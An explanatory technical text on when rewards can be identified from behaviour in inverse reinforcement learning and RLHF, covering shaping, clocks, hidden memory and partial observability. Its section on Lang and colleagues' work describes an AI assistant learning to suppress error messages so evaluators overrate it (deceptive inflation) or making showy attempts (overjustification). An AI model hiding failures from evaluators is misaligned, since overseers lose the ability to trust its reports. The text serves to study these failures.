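Kim and colleagues' result is compatible with the earlier one, in which even a perfectly known policy left |S| free numbers. The results differ because a known horizon makes the remaining time part of the state. The potential can then depend on the step, and it must be zero after the last step, when no more reward can follow.

This alone does not make the reward identifiable. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers the case where the reward may depend on the step. Every potential before the end is then free. In four-step runs, the mail robot can be in one state at the first step, two at the second, three at the third and all four at the last. That makes ten combinations of step and state, so ten of the 20 numbers are free.

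Almost all the ambiguity disappears if the reward is not allowed to depend on the step. Let D be the difference between two rewards that fit the robot's behaviour, and let W₀ to W₃ be the resulting differences in value at the four steps. At the last step there is no future, so D(s, a) = W₃(s), which does not depend on the action. At the step before, D(s, a) = W₂(s) − γW₃(s′), where s′ is the next state. D is the same function at both steps, so it cannot depend on the action here either, and W₃(s′) must be the same for both actions. At this step the robot can be in the office, the hallway without mail or the mailroom, and the actions from these three states link all four possible next states. W₃ and D are therefore constant.

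An endless process has no last step at which W must be zero, so the same W can apply at every step. Then D = W(s) − γE[W(s′)] does not depend on time, whichever W we choose.

An observer therefore needs to see how the agent behaves near the end. With γ = 0.9, a difference of 1 in the potentials at the end changes values 50 steps earlier by at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. An observer who sees only the beginning of long runs can hardly distinguish them from an endless process.

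### Clocks

If the mail robot's state also includes a clock that records whether the current step is even or odd, and the reward depends on that clock, the robot needs at least two steps to return to the same state. Going right in the office still leaves it there without mail, but the clock changes. With a clock that counts modulo k, every cycle length is a multiple of k because the clock must return to its starting value. Kim and colleagues' condition therefore fails for any k above 1.

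If 5 is added to the reward on even steps, the observer cannot detect the change from the robot's behaviour, however long the runs are. In a four-step run, the robot gets the extra reward on steps 0 and 2, for a discounted total of 5 + 0.81 × 5 = 9.05. It gets this total whatever it does, so its behaviour does not change.

Changing the discount factor or the environment also does not pin down a reward term g that depends only on the clock. Any such term adds Σ γᵗg(t mod k) to the return. This sum depends on the discount factor and the length of the run, but not on the agent's actions or the transition probabilities of the rest of the environment.

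In some environments, the original state already carries information about time. Shehab and colleagues tested a five-by-five grid with 15-step runs. The reward was identifiable up to a constant when the agent could sometimes stay in the same square, but not when it always had to move. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, every move changes the colour, so when the agent must always move, the colour reveals whether the step is even or odd. An extra reward on white squares then has no effect on behaviour.

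If the original graph has period p > 1, adding memory to the state cannot produce an aperiodic graph. Removing the memory from each state along any cycle in the product of the environment and the memory leaves a path in the original graph that has the same length and ends where it began. The length of that path must be a multiple of p, so the product's period is also a multiple of p.

In the exclusive-or task, for example, both actions move the agent to the other state, so the graph has period 2. Adding the last action to the state lets a reward express the task, but the observer still cannot tell whether the agent also gets a reward of 5 on every visit to s₀.

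Memory can, however, make an aperiodic graph periodic, as the clock does. The mail bit does not, because the robot can stay in the office or the mailroom without changing it. The even-or-odd record of deliveries also leaves the self-loops in place, and runs of eight steps are then enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

Kim and colleagues advise that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze should let the mouse stay still, because this creates a self-loop. But if the mouse's reward may vary with the time of day, the state must include the time, so staying still no longer returns the mouse to the same state and the guarantee is lost.

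In runs of fixed length, adding a clock to the state makes even more rewards indistinguishable, because the clock carries information about the time left. Suppose the mail robot always works for an even number of steps. Each run then divides into complete pairs of steps, and a potential that is zero at the beginning and end of every pair is also zero at the end of the run. Such a potential can move reward between the two steps of a pair without changing any run's total. It can take any value at each of the four room-and-mail states in the middle of a pair, and an overall constant is also free, which makes five free numbers. Watching runs of both even and odd length reduces these to two, one for each clock value.

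The table shows how many free numbers the mail robot's reward has when the reward may depend on everything in the state. In the last row, the robot works permanently in one of two identical buildings, and the observer watches robots in both.

| State in the model | Endless runs, one discount factor | Endless runs, two discount factors | Long enough runs of one fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room and mail | 4 | 1 | 1 |
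| Room, mail, and even or odd deliveries | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Room, mail, and even or odd steps | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Room, mail, and a permanent building | 8 | 2 | 2 |

### Contexts and other features the agent cannot influence

The robot's building is a fixed context, meaning that it differs between runs but never changes within one. The model therefore splits into two parts with no path between them. Suppose the robot gets 1 for each delivery in either building, and another 100 on every step if it works in the red one. The 100 raises the return of every policy in the red building by the same amount, so the robot behaves identically in both. Because each part of the model has its own free constant, the observer can learn what the robot wants within each building, but not which building it prefers.

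The same is true if the agent cannot see the context and has to form beliefs about it. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem can only listen or wait, and gets an extra 5 per step whenever the tiger is on the left. If it believes with probability 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, the extra reward averages 2.5. If the agent listens, that probability becomes 0.85 or 0.15 with equal chance, so the average is still 2.5. Listening does not move the tiger, so the extra reward does not change how much the agent should listen.

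Clocks and contexts are both what Rolland and colleagues call exogenous variables, features such as the weather whose next value depends only on their current value. An exogenous variable may affect everything else, including how the agent moves, but the agent cannot affect it. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, we cannot identify the reward up to a constant however many agents we observe in different environments, even if the variable behaves differently in each one.

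Let e be the feature, g(e) any reward that depends only on it, and W(e) the expected discounted sum of g from now on. Then g(e) = W(e) − γE[W(e′)], so adding g to the reward is potential shaping. Changing the environment or discount factor changes W, but the same g can still be added, so the reward still has a separate free constant for each value of the feature.

This applies only to rewards that depend on the feature alone. If the hallway roof leaks, a robot that dislikes getting wet will reveal this by avoiding the hallway when it rains, but a dislike of rain itself will not show in its behaviour. The argument also requires that the agent cannot choose when the run ends. A robot that could switch itself off would have a reason to keep working through a period of extra reward.

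In an extreme example from Kim and colleagues, every action leads to every state with equal probability, so the agent cannot influence any part of the state. Giving one state an extra reward of 10 leaves the policy completely random. Unlike with a clock, the total reward now differs between runs, but the agent cannot choose among them.

Sampling error can hide this kind of ambiguity. Suppose an observer estimates the weather probabilities from data, and by chance rain follows "left" 31 percent of the time and "right" 29 percent. The robot's actions then seem to affect the weather slightly, so the rank test may pass and the observer may infer a preference about rain from noise. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test. If the estimated transition matrices are accurate to within ε, the second-smallest singular value of the combined matrix must exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount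 factor. For two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 1.8ε.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour can often ignore these free constants. Rolland and colleagues tested a grid where a random wind pushes the agent, with the wind direction as part of the state. Adding agents that faced different wind distributions narrowed down the reward up to the fourth agent, but not after that. The reward was still not identifiable, but the one they recovered was good enough to train an optimal policy for a wind distribution that none of the four agents had faced.

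Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward gives the right behaviour under all transition probabilities close to the original ones, and under any safety limits, only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. This is compatible with the earlier result, though it looks like the opposite, because the nearby transition probabilities include some that let the agent slightly influence the wind. The agent's preferences about the wind would then affect its behaviour, and the earlier data contain no information about those preferences.

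This suggests learning such preferences by giving the agent some control over the feature. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an experimenter who can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states. If the reward depends only on the state, the experimenter can determine it up to an additive constant and a positive scale by observing behaviour in a small number of well-chosen environments. For example, to find out which building the mail robot prefers, the experimenter could open a door between the buildings and see where the robot goes.

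No experiment can put some kinds of memory under a robot's control. An experimenter can let the robot reset a clock on the wall, but cannot build an environment where its actions change how many steps have passed. Amin and Singh count two rewards as equivalent only if they lead to the same behaviour in every environment on the given states. If those states include the true step count, the definition covers environments that nobody could build, so some rewards count as different even though no experiment could tell them apart.

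The other option is to restrict the reward in advance. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model had 400 states, so identifying an unrestricted reward would have required a rank of 799, and data from two levels of volatility gave only 552. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's sales, remaining capital and investment, and recovered all three weights exactly. Not even a constant was left undetermined, because no combination of the three features is the same in every state and action. But the assumption also ruled out any reward for productivity itself, and no data on the firm's choices could have tested that exclusion.

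## When the observer and the agent use different states

The results so far assume that the observer and the agent use the same states. In practice, an observer often has to choose the states without knowing what the agent remembers or can see.

### An agent that remembers more than the observer sees

Suppose an observer can see which room the mail robot is in, but not whether it has mail. On its usual round, the robot goes from the office through the hallway to the mailroom and back, delivering one load every four steps. The observer sees it leave the office and the mailroom without waiting, and turn left and right equally often in the hallway. If the robot's choices depended only on the room, these frequencies would mean it was indifferent between the two directions.

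This account fits a simple reward in which the robot loses 1 whenever it walks into a wall and otherwise gets nothing. Under this reward, the robot should leave the office and the mailroom immediately, and both directions from the hallway are equally good. The reward has nothing to do with mail, so a new robot trained on it could shuttle between the office and the hallway forever.

The account matches the robot's frequencies but not its behaviour. Any reward on rooms leads to a policy that treats every visit to the hallway alike. If such a robot goes right with probability p, the chance that it went left on the previous visit and goes right on this one, making a delivery, is p(1 − p). It is in the hallway at most every second step, so it delivers at most p(1 − p)/2 loads per step. This is largest when p is one half, at one delivery every eight steps, and the real robot delivers twice as often.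 The observer can measure the delivery rate without seeing any mail, by counting trips from the mailroom straight through to the office. The robot's turns also alternate perfectly, which ten coin tosses would do only one time in 512.

Even if the observer could see the robot's rewards, a model based on rooms would still fail. Only going right from the hallway earns a reward, so the best policy for the average rewards is to go right there every time, and a robot that followed it would never collect any mail.

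In this case, the observer only has to add the previous room to the state. The robot always has mail when it enters the hallway from the mailroom and never when it enters from the office, so the previous room carries the same information as the mail bit. This works because the hidden memory depends only on events the observer can see. The observer still has to work out which events to record, which some of the algorithms in the next section automate.

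### Evaluators with hidden moods

People who judge the output of AI systems also have internal states that a learning algorithm does not see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, an algorithm fits a reward model to their judgements, and the AI system learns to score highly on that model. In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) consider an evaluator who becomes amused, frustrated or more confident while reading a language model's answer. The evaluator's satisfaction at each point depends on the text and on this internal state, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. Reward machines are a special case in which the internal state is the machine's state.

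Kausik and colleagues prove that an algorithm that ignores the history can fall short of the best policy by a fixed amount in every episode, however long it learns. Treating the whole history as the state avoids this problem, but with S observed states, A actions and H steps, an algorithm could then have to learn transition probabilities for about (SA)ᴴ histories. Only the reward depends on the history, so their own algorithms learn transition probabilities on the original states, and the error from estimating them grows only polynomially with S, A and H. The remaining error depends on how varied the candidate rewards are.

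That remaining error can be very large. In one of the paper's examples, a person tries to open a combination lock that clicks after each digit if every digit so far is right. With four digits and ten options for each, the person needs at most 40 tries if they can hear the clicks, but could need all 10,000 without them. More generally, if feedback comes only at the end, every algorithm's total shortfall over T attempts can grow at least as fast as √(AᴴT). With feedback at every digit, the paper's measure of difficulty falls from at least Aᴴ − 2 to A. This is a reason to ask evaluators about intermediate steps, such as those in a mathematical proof.

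These guarantees assume that the visible history determines the evaluator's internal state, even though the algorithm does not know how. Annoyance at a repeated phrase fits this assumption, but irritability after a bad night's sleep does not, because the history does not record how the evaluator slept. The standard method treats disagreement between raters as noise around a fixed preference function. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers shifts in raters' internal states as an alternative explanation for preference labels. The data typically consist of prompts, responses and labels, often with timestamps, so an analyst would have little evidence for distinguishing a change of mood from a real preference.

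### An agent that sees less than the observer

Suppose a person leaves for work every morning without looking outside, and it rains on 30 percent of days. Taking an umbrella is worth 10 in the rain and −2 on a dry day, and leaving it at home is worth 0. An observer in the street can see the weather, but the person's choice depends only on the average,

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1.6.

If it rains on 30% of days, an umbrella worth 3 in the rain and 1 on a dry day has the same average value as one worth −4 in the rain and 4 on a dry day. An observer cannot tell from the person's choices which pair of values is right.

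Under a maximum-entropy policy with λ = 1, the person takes the umbrella on 83 percent of days, wet or dry. An observer who assumes that the person can see the weather would also wrongly conclude that the umbrella is worth 1.6 in any weather and that the person does not mind getting wet.

Potential shaping remains undetectable when the agent's view of the state is limited. The shaping terms telescope along the states that occur, whether or not the agent sees them, so the usual argument also applies to policies that use only what the agent sees.

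The limited view also makes other changes undetectable. Let D(s, a) be a change to the reward for taking action a in hidden state s. An agent with belief b responds only to the average Σ b(s)D(s, a), so D has no effect if this average is zero for every belief the agent can have. In the umbrella example, the person has only one belief, so D can add 7 to the umbrella's value in the rain and subtract 3 on a dry day, or use any multiple of these two changes. The arithmetic is the same as for S′-redistribution. If we treat the weather as something the person discovers after leaving home, it becomes part of the next state, and D is an S′-redistribution.

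Fewer of these changes are possible when the agent's beliefs vary. Suppose the person sometimes hears a forecast that raises the chance of rain to 60 percent, and the observer can tell from the person's choices that the umbrella is then worth 5.2 on average. If x is its value in the rain and y its value on a dry day, then

0.3x + 0.7y = 1.6 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 5.2.

The only solution is x = 10 and y = −2. With n hidden states, the agent needs n linearly independent beliefs to rule out every change of this kind. An agent in the tiger problem has two such beliefs after hearing one sound.

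This calculation requires the observer to know what the agent believed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) assumes that the observer knows the agent's transition and observation probabilities. An observer who also has a record of the agent's observations can compute the agent's belief at every step and use these beliefs as the states for IRL.

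Neuroscientists cannot assume that an animal understands their experiment correctly. *Rational Thoughts in Neural Codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) uses inverse rational control, which assumes that the animal acts rationally according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong. The method searches for the model and reward that together make the animal's recorded actions most likely. This relaxes Choi and Kim's assumption, but it means that a change in the inferred beliefs can be offset by a change in the inferred rewards. For example, a person who thinks rain has a 60 percent chance, and values the umbrella at 4 in the rain and −2 on a dry day, also gets an average value of 1.6. Data from varied situations can help, because the same model and reward have to explain all of them.

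### Feedback from people with a partial view

The ambiguity about the umbrella does no harm if the observer only wants to predict the same person's choices, but it matters if someone uses the inferred reward to train an agent that can see the weather. With the values −4 and 4, that agent would carry an umbrella only on dry days.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in RLHF, where evaluators often see only part of what an AI system did. Let G be the vector of true returns for all possible state sequences. When an evaluator sees an observation sequence o, they assign a probability B(s|o) to each state sequence s that could have produced it. These probabilities form a belief matrix B, with a row for each observation sequence and a column for each state sequence. The entry of BG for o is the return the evaluator expects after seeing o. The evaluator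 compares runs as in the usual model of noisy comparisons, but uses these expected returns in place of the true ones.

Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything. As a result, if a given state always produces the same observation, RLHF learns how good a run looks to the evaluator and treats that as the run's actual quality.

#### An assistant that hides its errors

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. The assistant can use default logging or suppress error messages, and the evaluator sees only the log. The evaluator dislikes a hidden failure more than a visible one by an amount r.

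| After installing the drivers, the assistant | The log then shows | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Nothing more | 1 |
| Installs CUDA successfully | Success | 11 |
| Fails, with default logging | An error | −4 |
| Fails, with errors suppressed | Nothing more | −4 − r |

Suppose an evaluator who sees nothing more in the log believes with probability h that the assistant hid a failure. The expected return is 1 − h(5 + r), compared with −4 for a visible error. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it whenever h is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83 percent if r is 1. Even an evaluator who thinks the assistant probably hid a failure can teach it to hide failures.

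A more suspicious evaluator can instead lead RLHF to favour an attempt that is not worth making. Suppose the installation works only 10 percent of the time, so that the assistant should stop after the drivers and take the return of 1. If h is 0.9, the evaluator values the silent log at −4.4. It values an open attempt correctly, at its expected return of 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.5. RLHF therefore favours the open attempt over stopping, because the attempt shows that the assistant is not hiding anything.

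Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the assistant raises its apparent return while increasing how much the evaluator overestimates it. In overjustification, the assistant gives up true return while reducing how much the evaluator underestimates it. They prove that if each state produces a fixed observation, a policy that maximizes only apparent return must do at least one of these, compared with a policy that maximizes only true return.

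#### What remains unknown when the beliefs are known

An algorithm that knows B can do better, because it can fit BG to the feedback instead of G. It still cannot distinguish G from G + G′ if BG′ = 0, meaning that the change averages out to zero under every belief the evaluator might hold. Lang and colleagues also require G′ to be a possible return function, one that adds up discounted rewards for individual states. If Γ is the matrix that turns rewards into returns, they prove that feedback determines the return up to an additive constant and the linear subspace

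ker B ∩ im Γ,

where ker B contains every change with BG′ = 0, and im Γ contains every possible return function.

In the CUDA example, this subspace contains dangerous changes. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely, we can add 100 to the reward for success with errors suppressed and subtract 100 from the reward for success with default logging. The feedback stays the same, but an assistant trained on the new reward would suppress errors. This change can make a different policy optimal, unlike potential shaping, which under the usual conditions changes every run's return by the same constant.

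In a second example, restricting the reward can remove the ambiguity. The assistant installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A quiet success with NumPy leaves the same log as stopping after Python, so the evaluator cannot tell these two runs apart. However, the states in the run that stops after Python also occur in other runs that the evaluator can identify, and adding and subtracting the returns of those runs gives its return. The feedback then determines the return of the quiet success as well.

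Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator and r = 1. They trained a reward model on the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs, then computed the best policy for the learned reward.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the evaluator's beliefs | Truly best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50% of the time, h = 0.5 | Installs with errors suppressed | Installs with errors suppressed | Installs with default logging |
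| CUDA works 10% of the time, h = 0.9 | Installs with default logging | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy works 50% of the time, evaluator 90% sure that silence means success | Stops after Python | Installs with default logging | Installs with default logging |
| NumPy works 50% of the time, evaluator 10% sure that silence means success | Installs with a long log that the evaluator dislikes | Installs with default logging | Installs with default logging |

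Modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four settings, and standard RLHF in none. The one failure was in a CUDA setting, which fits the theory because the CUDA example leaves the return ambiguous. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the other CUDA setting to luck for the same reason. The experiments are a proof of concept in very small environments, and the algorithm was given the evaluator's exact beliefs. Lang and colleagues also prove that when the return is not ambiguous, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

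#### Beliefs about features, and beliefs the algorithm has to estimate

Real evaluators do not assign probabilities to whole sequences of states, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that they judge how strongly certain features are present, such as a robot hand grasping a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Given their beliefs, the algorithm could attribute their approval to grasping. The ambiguity disappears when the evaluators' beliefs about different observations are varied enough to span all the combinations of features that can occur. The two beliefs about rain meet this condition.

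Lang and Forré also show that the algorithm can use a more flexible belief model in place of the true one. This works if the flexible model can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but leave testing this to future work.

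Sometimes the learning system cannot see the state either. In a conversation, for example, it sees the user's words but not the user's goals. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, point out that two histories can end in the same observation but support different beliefs about the hidden state. A reward model that uses only the latest observation must give both histories the same reward, even if their expected rewards differ. Their method therefore estimates a model of the hidden state from data, uses it to compute beliefs, and fits the reward to those beliefs. Collecting more comparisons from people shrinks one part of their bound on the reward error, but not the part due to errors in the model of the hidden state.

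The bound assumes that the influence of past states fades quickly. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states, and κ_Φ the smallest overlap between their observation probabilities, where 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap. Zolnouri and Cayci require (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) to be below 1. In the tiger problem, the tiger never moves, so κ_P is 0. Sounds that are 85 percent accurate give a κ_Φ of 0.3, so the product is 3.1 and the condition fails. It also fails for any other hidden fact that never changes, such as a user's native language. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so beliefs might still be reliable in these cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

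### Two memories that explain the same behaviour

An observer may also find more than one memory that explains everything the agent has done. The mail robot repeatedly goes left twice and then right twice. A mail bit explains this pattern, but so does a clock that counts the steps of each round from 0 to 3. A patrol robot with this clock might earn 1 for being in the mailroom after two steps of each round and 1 for being in the office after four. Starting from the office, it would make exactly the same moves as the mail robot, although its reward does not depend on mail.

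The two memories lead to different equivalence classes. The mail bit leaves four free numbers, and a second discount factor reduces them to one. With the clock, all twelve combinations of room and step can occur if the robot's actions vary, so there are twelve free numbers. A second discount factor reduces them to four, one for each value of the clock.

The observer can tell the two explanations apart by holding the robot in the hallway for two steps, because the clock keeps running while the mail bit stays the same. Suppose the robot was on its way to collect mail. If it uses the mail bit, it still has no mail and goes left when released, but if it is on patrol, it is now due in the office and goes right.

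| | Mail bit | Four-step clock |
|---|---|---|
| States that can occur | 4 | 12 |
| Free numbers in endless runs, one discount factor | 4 | 12 |
| Free numbers in endless runs, two discount factors | 1 | 4 |
| Move after a two-step hold on the way to the mailroom | Left | Right |
| Move after a two-step hold on the way back | Right | Left |

Holding the robot for four steps would reveal nothing, because the clock would return to the same value. If the robot occasionally makes mistakes, these may distinguish the explanations without any intervention. If it walks into the office wall at the start of a round and loses a step, a mail robot still goes to the mailroom, one step late. A patrol robot can no longer get there on time, so it skips the mailroom for that round and makes sure it is in the office at the end.

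Some pairs of memories need a different test. A robot that remembers whether it last visited the mailroom or the office moves the same way as one that keeps track of its mail, even after someone holds it in the hallway. To tell them apart, someone would have to take the mail away while the robot is heading back to the office. A robot that tracks its mail would then return to the mailroom, while one that remembers its last room would continue to the office. The test has to change one memory without changing the other, so the observer must already have both explanations in mind.

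### What theorems about wrong models cover

Skalse and Abate study when an observer with a wrong model of the agent can still infer an acceptable reward. Let f be the observer's assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, and let g be how they actually do. The observer sees g(R) for the true reward R and looks for a reward that would produce the same behaviour under f. Then f is robust to g if every reward the observer could infer is equivalent to the true one for the observer's purpose, f can produce any behaviour that g can, and the observer could identify the reward well enough if f were correct.

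The error an observer can tolerate depends on the model and the purpose. Boltzmann rationality is another common model of imperfect choice, in which the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the optimal value of action a in state s.

| Observer's model | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
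|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent gives every action some probability and the best actions the most | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong λ |

An observer who has the wrong transition probabilities has no such protection. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where rewards that rank all policies in the same order are at distance 0. For all three models in the table, they prove that any error in the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more. In the umbrella example, adding 700 to the umbrella's value in the rain and subtracting 300 on a dry day leaves its average value unchanged if the chance of rain is 30 percent, but raises it by 10 if the chance is 31 percent. The undetected part of the reward can be arbitrarily large,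 so a tiny error in the probability can have a large effect. This does not contradict Lang and colleagues' result that small errors in assumed beliefs do little harm, because their result applies only when feedback leaves no ambiguity in the return.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as serious in the worst case. Skalse and Abate prove that under any continuous model, two almost identical policies can come from rewards that are as different as possible. But their proof uses rewards very close to zero, which leave an agent nearly indifferent to everything, and they consider such rewards unlikely in practice.

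These theorems require f and g to be defined on the same set of reward functions, so both must use the same states and actions. The theorems therefore do not cover an observer with the wrong state space. If an observer sees only rooms, the observer's set of reward functions contains no reward for delivering mail, and the theorems place no limit on how far the observer's inference can be from the truth.

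We can sometimes restate the problem so that they do apply. In the umbrella example, we can let the state be the weather for both the person and the observer. Then f is the assumption that the person sees the weather, and g describes a person who does not. Skalse and Abate prove that if g produces the same behaviour for two rewards that are not equivalent, no model is robust to g. Under g, the values 10 and −2 produce the same behaviour as 3 and 1, but someone who sees the weather should leave the umbrella at home on dry days under the first pair and always take it under the second. So no model of the person, even a correct one, can guarantee that the observer learns from these choices what someone who sees the weather should do.

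The mail robot example is harder to restate, because an observer who considers only rewards on rooms makes no prediction about a robot with any other kind of reward. If the observer records the order of the robot's turns, they can at least tell from the perfect alternation that something is wrong, since no reward on rooms could produce it. An observer who records only how often the robot turns each way can't tell, because the wall penalty fits those frequencies exactly.

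## Inferring the agent's memory and its reward together

Adding the previous room to the state is enough to explain the mail robot's behaviour, but an observer has to think of adding it. A program can instead search for a suitable memory. Hyde and Santos's method does this from trajectories that include the rewards. In IRL the trajectories don't include rewards, so the program must infer both the memory and the reward from behaviour. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) give an algorithm for this problem and prove how much behaviour it needs.

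### From differences in behaviour to a memory

The algorithm assumes that the agent's reward comes from a reward machine, the kind of finite automaton described earlier. The paper calls the machine's memory states nodes. Each environment state has one label, such as "mailroom", and the machine moves between nodes as it reads the labels. The agent follows a maximum-entropy policy on the pairs of state and node. The observer sees the states and their labels, but neither the rewards nor the current node.

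The observer's data are the action probabilities in each state after each possible sequence of labels. If σ is a label sequence and δ(σ) is the node that the machine reaches after reading it, then

π_observed(a|s, σ) = π_agent(a|s, δ(σ)).

The agent's choices depend only on the state and the node. So if two sequences lead to different action probabilities in the same state, they must end in different nodes. The converse is false, because an agent can behave identically in two different nodes.

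Suppose the labels for the mail robot are its three rooms. After the sequence office, hallway, the robot usually goes left. After the sequence office, hallway, mailroom, hallway, it usually goes right. These sequences must end in different nodes, so a machine with one node cannot explain the robot's behaviour.

The algorithm collects all such pairs of sequences and gives them to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a set of logical conditions. There is one variable for each possible arrow in the machine, which is true if label k moves the machine from node i to node j. A machine with four nodes and four labels has 64 of these variables. The solver has to meet the following conditions:

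- each node has exactly one outgoing arrow for each label;
- the two sequences in each pair lead from the starting node to different nodes;
- if the designer knows that the time spent in one place does not matter, reading the same label again leaves the node unchanged.

The algorithm starts with a one-node machine and adds a node each time the solver finds no solution, so it ends with the smallest machine that fits. For the mail robot, this machine has two nodes and is the same as the mail bit.

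The algorithm then infers the rewards by running ordinary IRL on the pairs of state and node, using the linear equations from *Learning True Objectives*. It allows only rewards that depend on the current node and the next label. For the mail robot, this restriction still leaves two free numbers, one for each node, so the ambiguity between collecting and delivering remains.

### How much history is enough

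Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent in a given environment if their maximum-entropy policies give the same action probabilities in every state after every possible label sequence. Policy-equivalent machines may have different nodes, different rewards or both. When both machines have only one node, policy-equivalence is the usual equivalence of rewards under maximum-entropy policies.

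An observer who has seen only short sequences may choose a machine that is not policy-equivalent to the true one. Suppose the observer knows how the mail robot acts after sequences of up to five labels. A machine that records whether the robot has ever visited the mailroom is consistent with all of this behaviour. The first sequence in which the robot fetches mail, delivers it and returns to the hallway has six labels: office, hallway, mailroom, hallway, office, hallway. The robot then usually goes left again, which rules this machine out.

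The paper's main theorem gives a length that is always sufficient. If the environment has |S| states and the true machine has at most u nodes, the action probabilities after sequences of up to

|S|u²

labels are enough for the algorithm to find a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. For the mail robot, the bound is 3 × 2² = 12.

To prove this, we can run the true machine and the learned one side by side as the agent moves. Each step combines an environment state, a node of the true machine and a node of the learned one, and there are at most |S|u² such combinations.

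Now suppose the learned machine fits all sequences up to this length but fails on longer ones. Then two sequences end in the same state and the same node of the learned machine, but the agent behaves differently after one than after the other. Any sequence with more than |S|u² labels passes twice through some combination of state, node of the learned machine and node of the true machine. Cutting out everything between the two visits leaves a possible sequence that ends in the same combination. Repeating this shortens both sequences to at most |S|u² labels.

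The shortened sequences end in the same nodes of the true machine as the originals, so the agent still behaves differently after them. They also still end in the same node of the learned machine. But the solver has checked all pairs of this length and made sure that sequences followed by different behaviour end in different nodes, so this is impossible.

The theorem requires a known limit on the number of nodes. Without one, no finite record could rule out an agent that counts its steps and changes its behaviour after the thousandth.

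In practice, much shorter sequences can be enough. Shehab and colleagues tested a robot that patrols four rooms, A, B, C and D, in order. The rooms fill a grid of 16 squares and the machine has four nodes, so the bound is 16 × 4² = 256. With sequences of up to six labels, the solver found six solutions. These were all the same machine, with the three nodes other than the starting one named in each of the six possible ways.

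The condition about repeated labels reduced the number of pairs from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from about seven seconds to less than one.

In a second version of the task, a hallway separates the rooms and the grid has only nine squares. The bound falls to 144, but the robot now passes through the hallway, so reaching the last node takes five labels instead of three. The researchers used sequences of up to nine labels and again recovered the machine up to the names of its nodes. The sequence length an observer needs therefore depends on how quickly the agent can reach each node, which the bound does not account for.

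### When success and failure look the same

The algorithm does not always recover the true memory. In one of the paper's tests, an agent moves three coloured blocks between three piles. It should build one configuration and then another, while avoiding a forbidden one. It gets a reward of 1 at every step after it succeeds, but if it builds the forbidden configuration, it gets 0.2 immediately and nothing afterwards. The true machine has four nodes, two of which represent success and failure.

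Once the agent reaches either of these nodes, nothing it does can change its reward, so it acts at random. The algorithm therefore never finds a pair of sequences that separates the two nodes, and returns a three-node machine that merges them.

This smaller machine can still explain the agent's behaviour. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 on success and on every later step has a discounted value of 100. The three-node machine can give the whole 100 on success and nothing afterwards, which leaves the agent's incentives unchanged. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only a policy-equivalent machine. But the inferred memory no longer records whether the agent succeeded or failed.

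When Shehab and colleagues allowed the solver four nodes, it found more than 1,000 solutions. They take this as a sign that recovering the true machine requires longer sequences. Longer sequences might rule out some solutions, but they could not single out the true machine, because the agent acts at random after both success and failure. However long the sequences are, the solver can use the fourth node to split the merged node arbitrarily.

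Choosing the smallest machine avoids this problem. It also rules out memories that fit the mail robot's behaviour but add nothing to the explanation, such as the even-or-odd record of deliveries. But it can remove memory that the true reward uses, as it does in the block-stacking task.

### Working from recorded behaviour

In these tests, the algorithm had the exact action probabilities. A real observer has to estimate them from a limited number of demonstrations, and chance differences between the estimates could make the solver separate sequences that belong together.

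Shehab and colleagues therefore count two sequences as different only when the evidence is strong. After n visits to a state, the total error in the estimated probabilities exceeds ε with probability at most

(2^|A| − 2) exp(−nε²/2),

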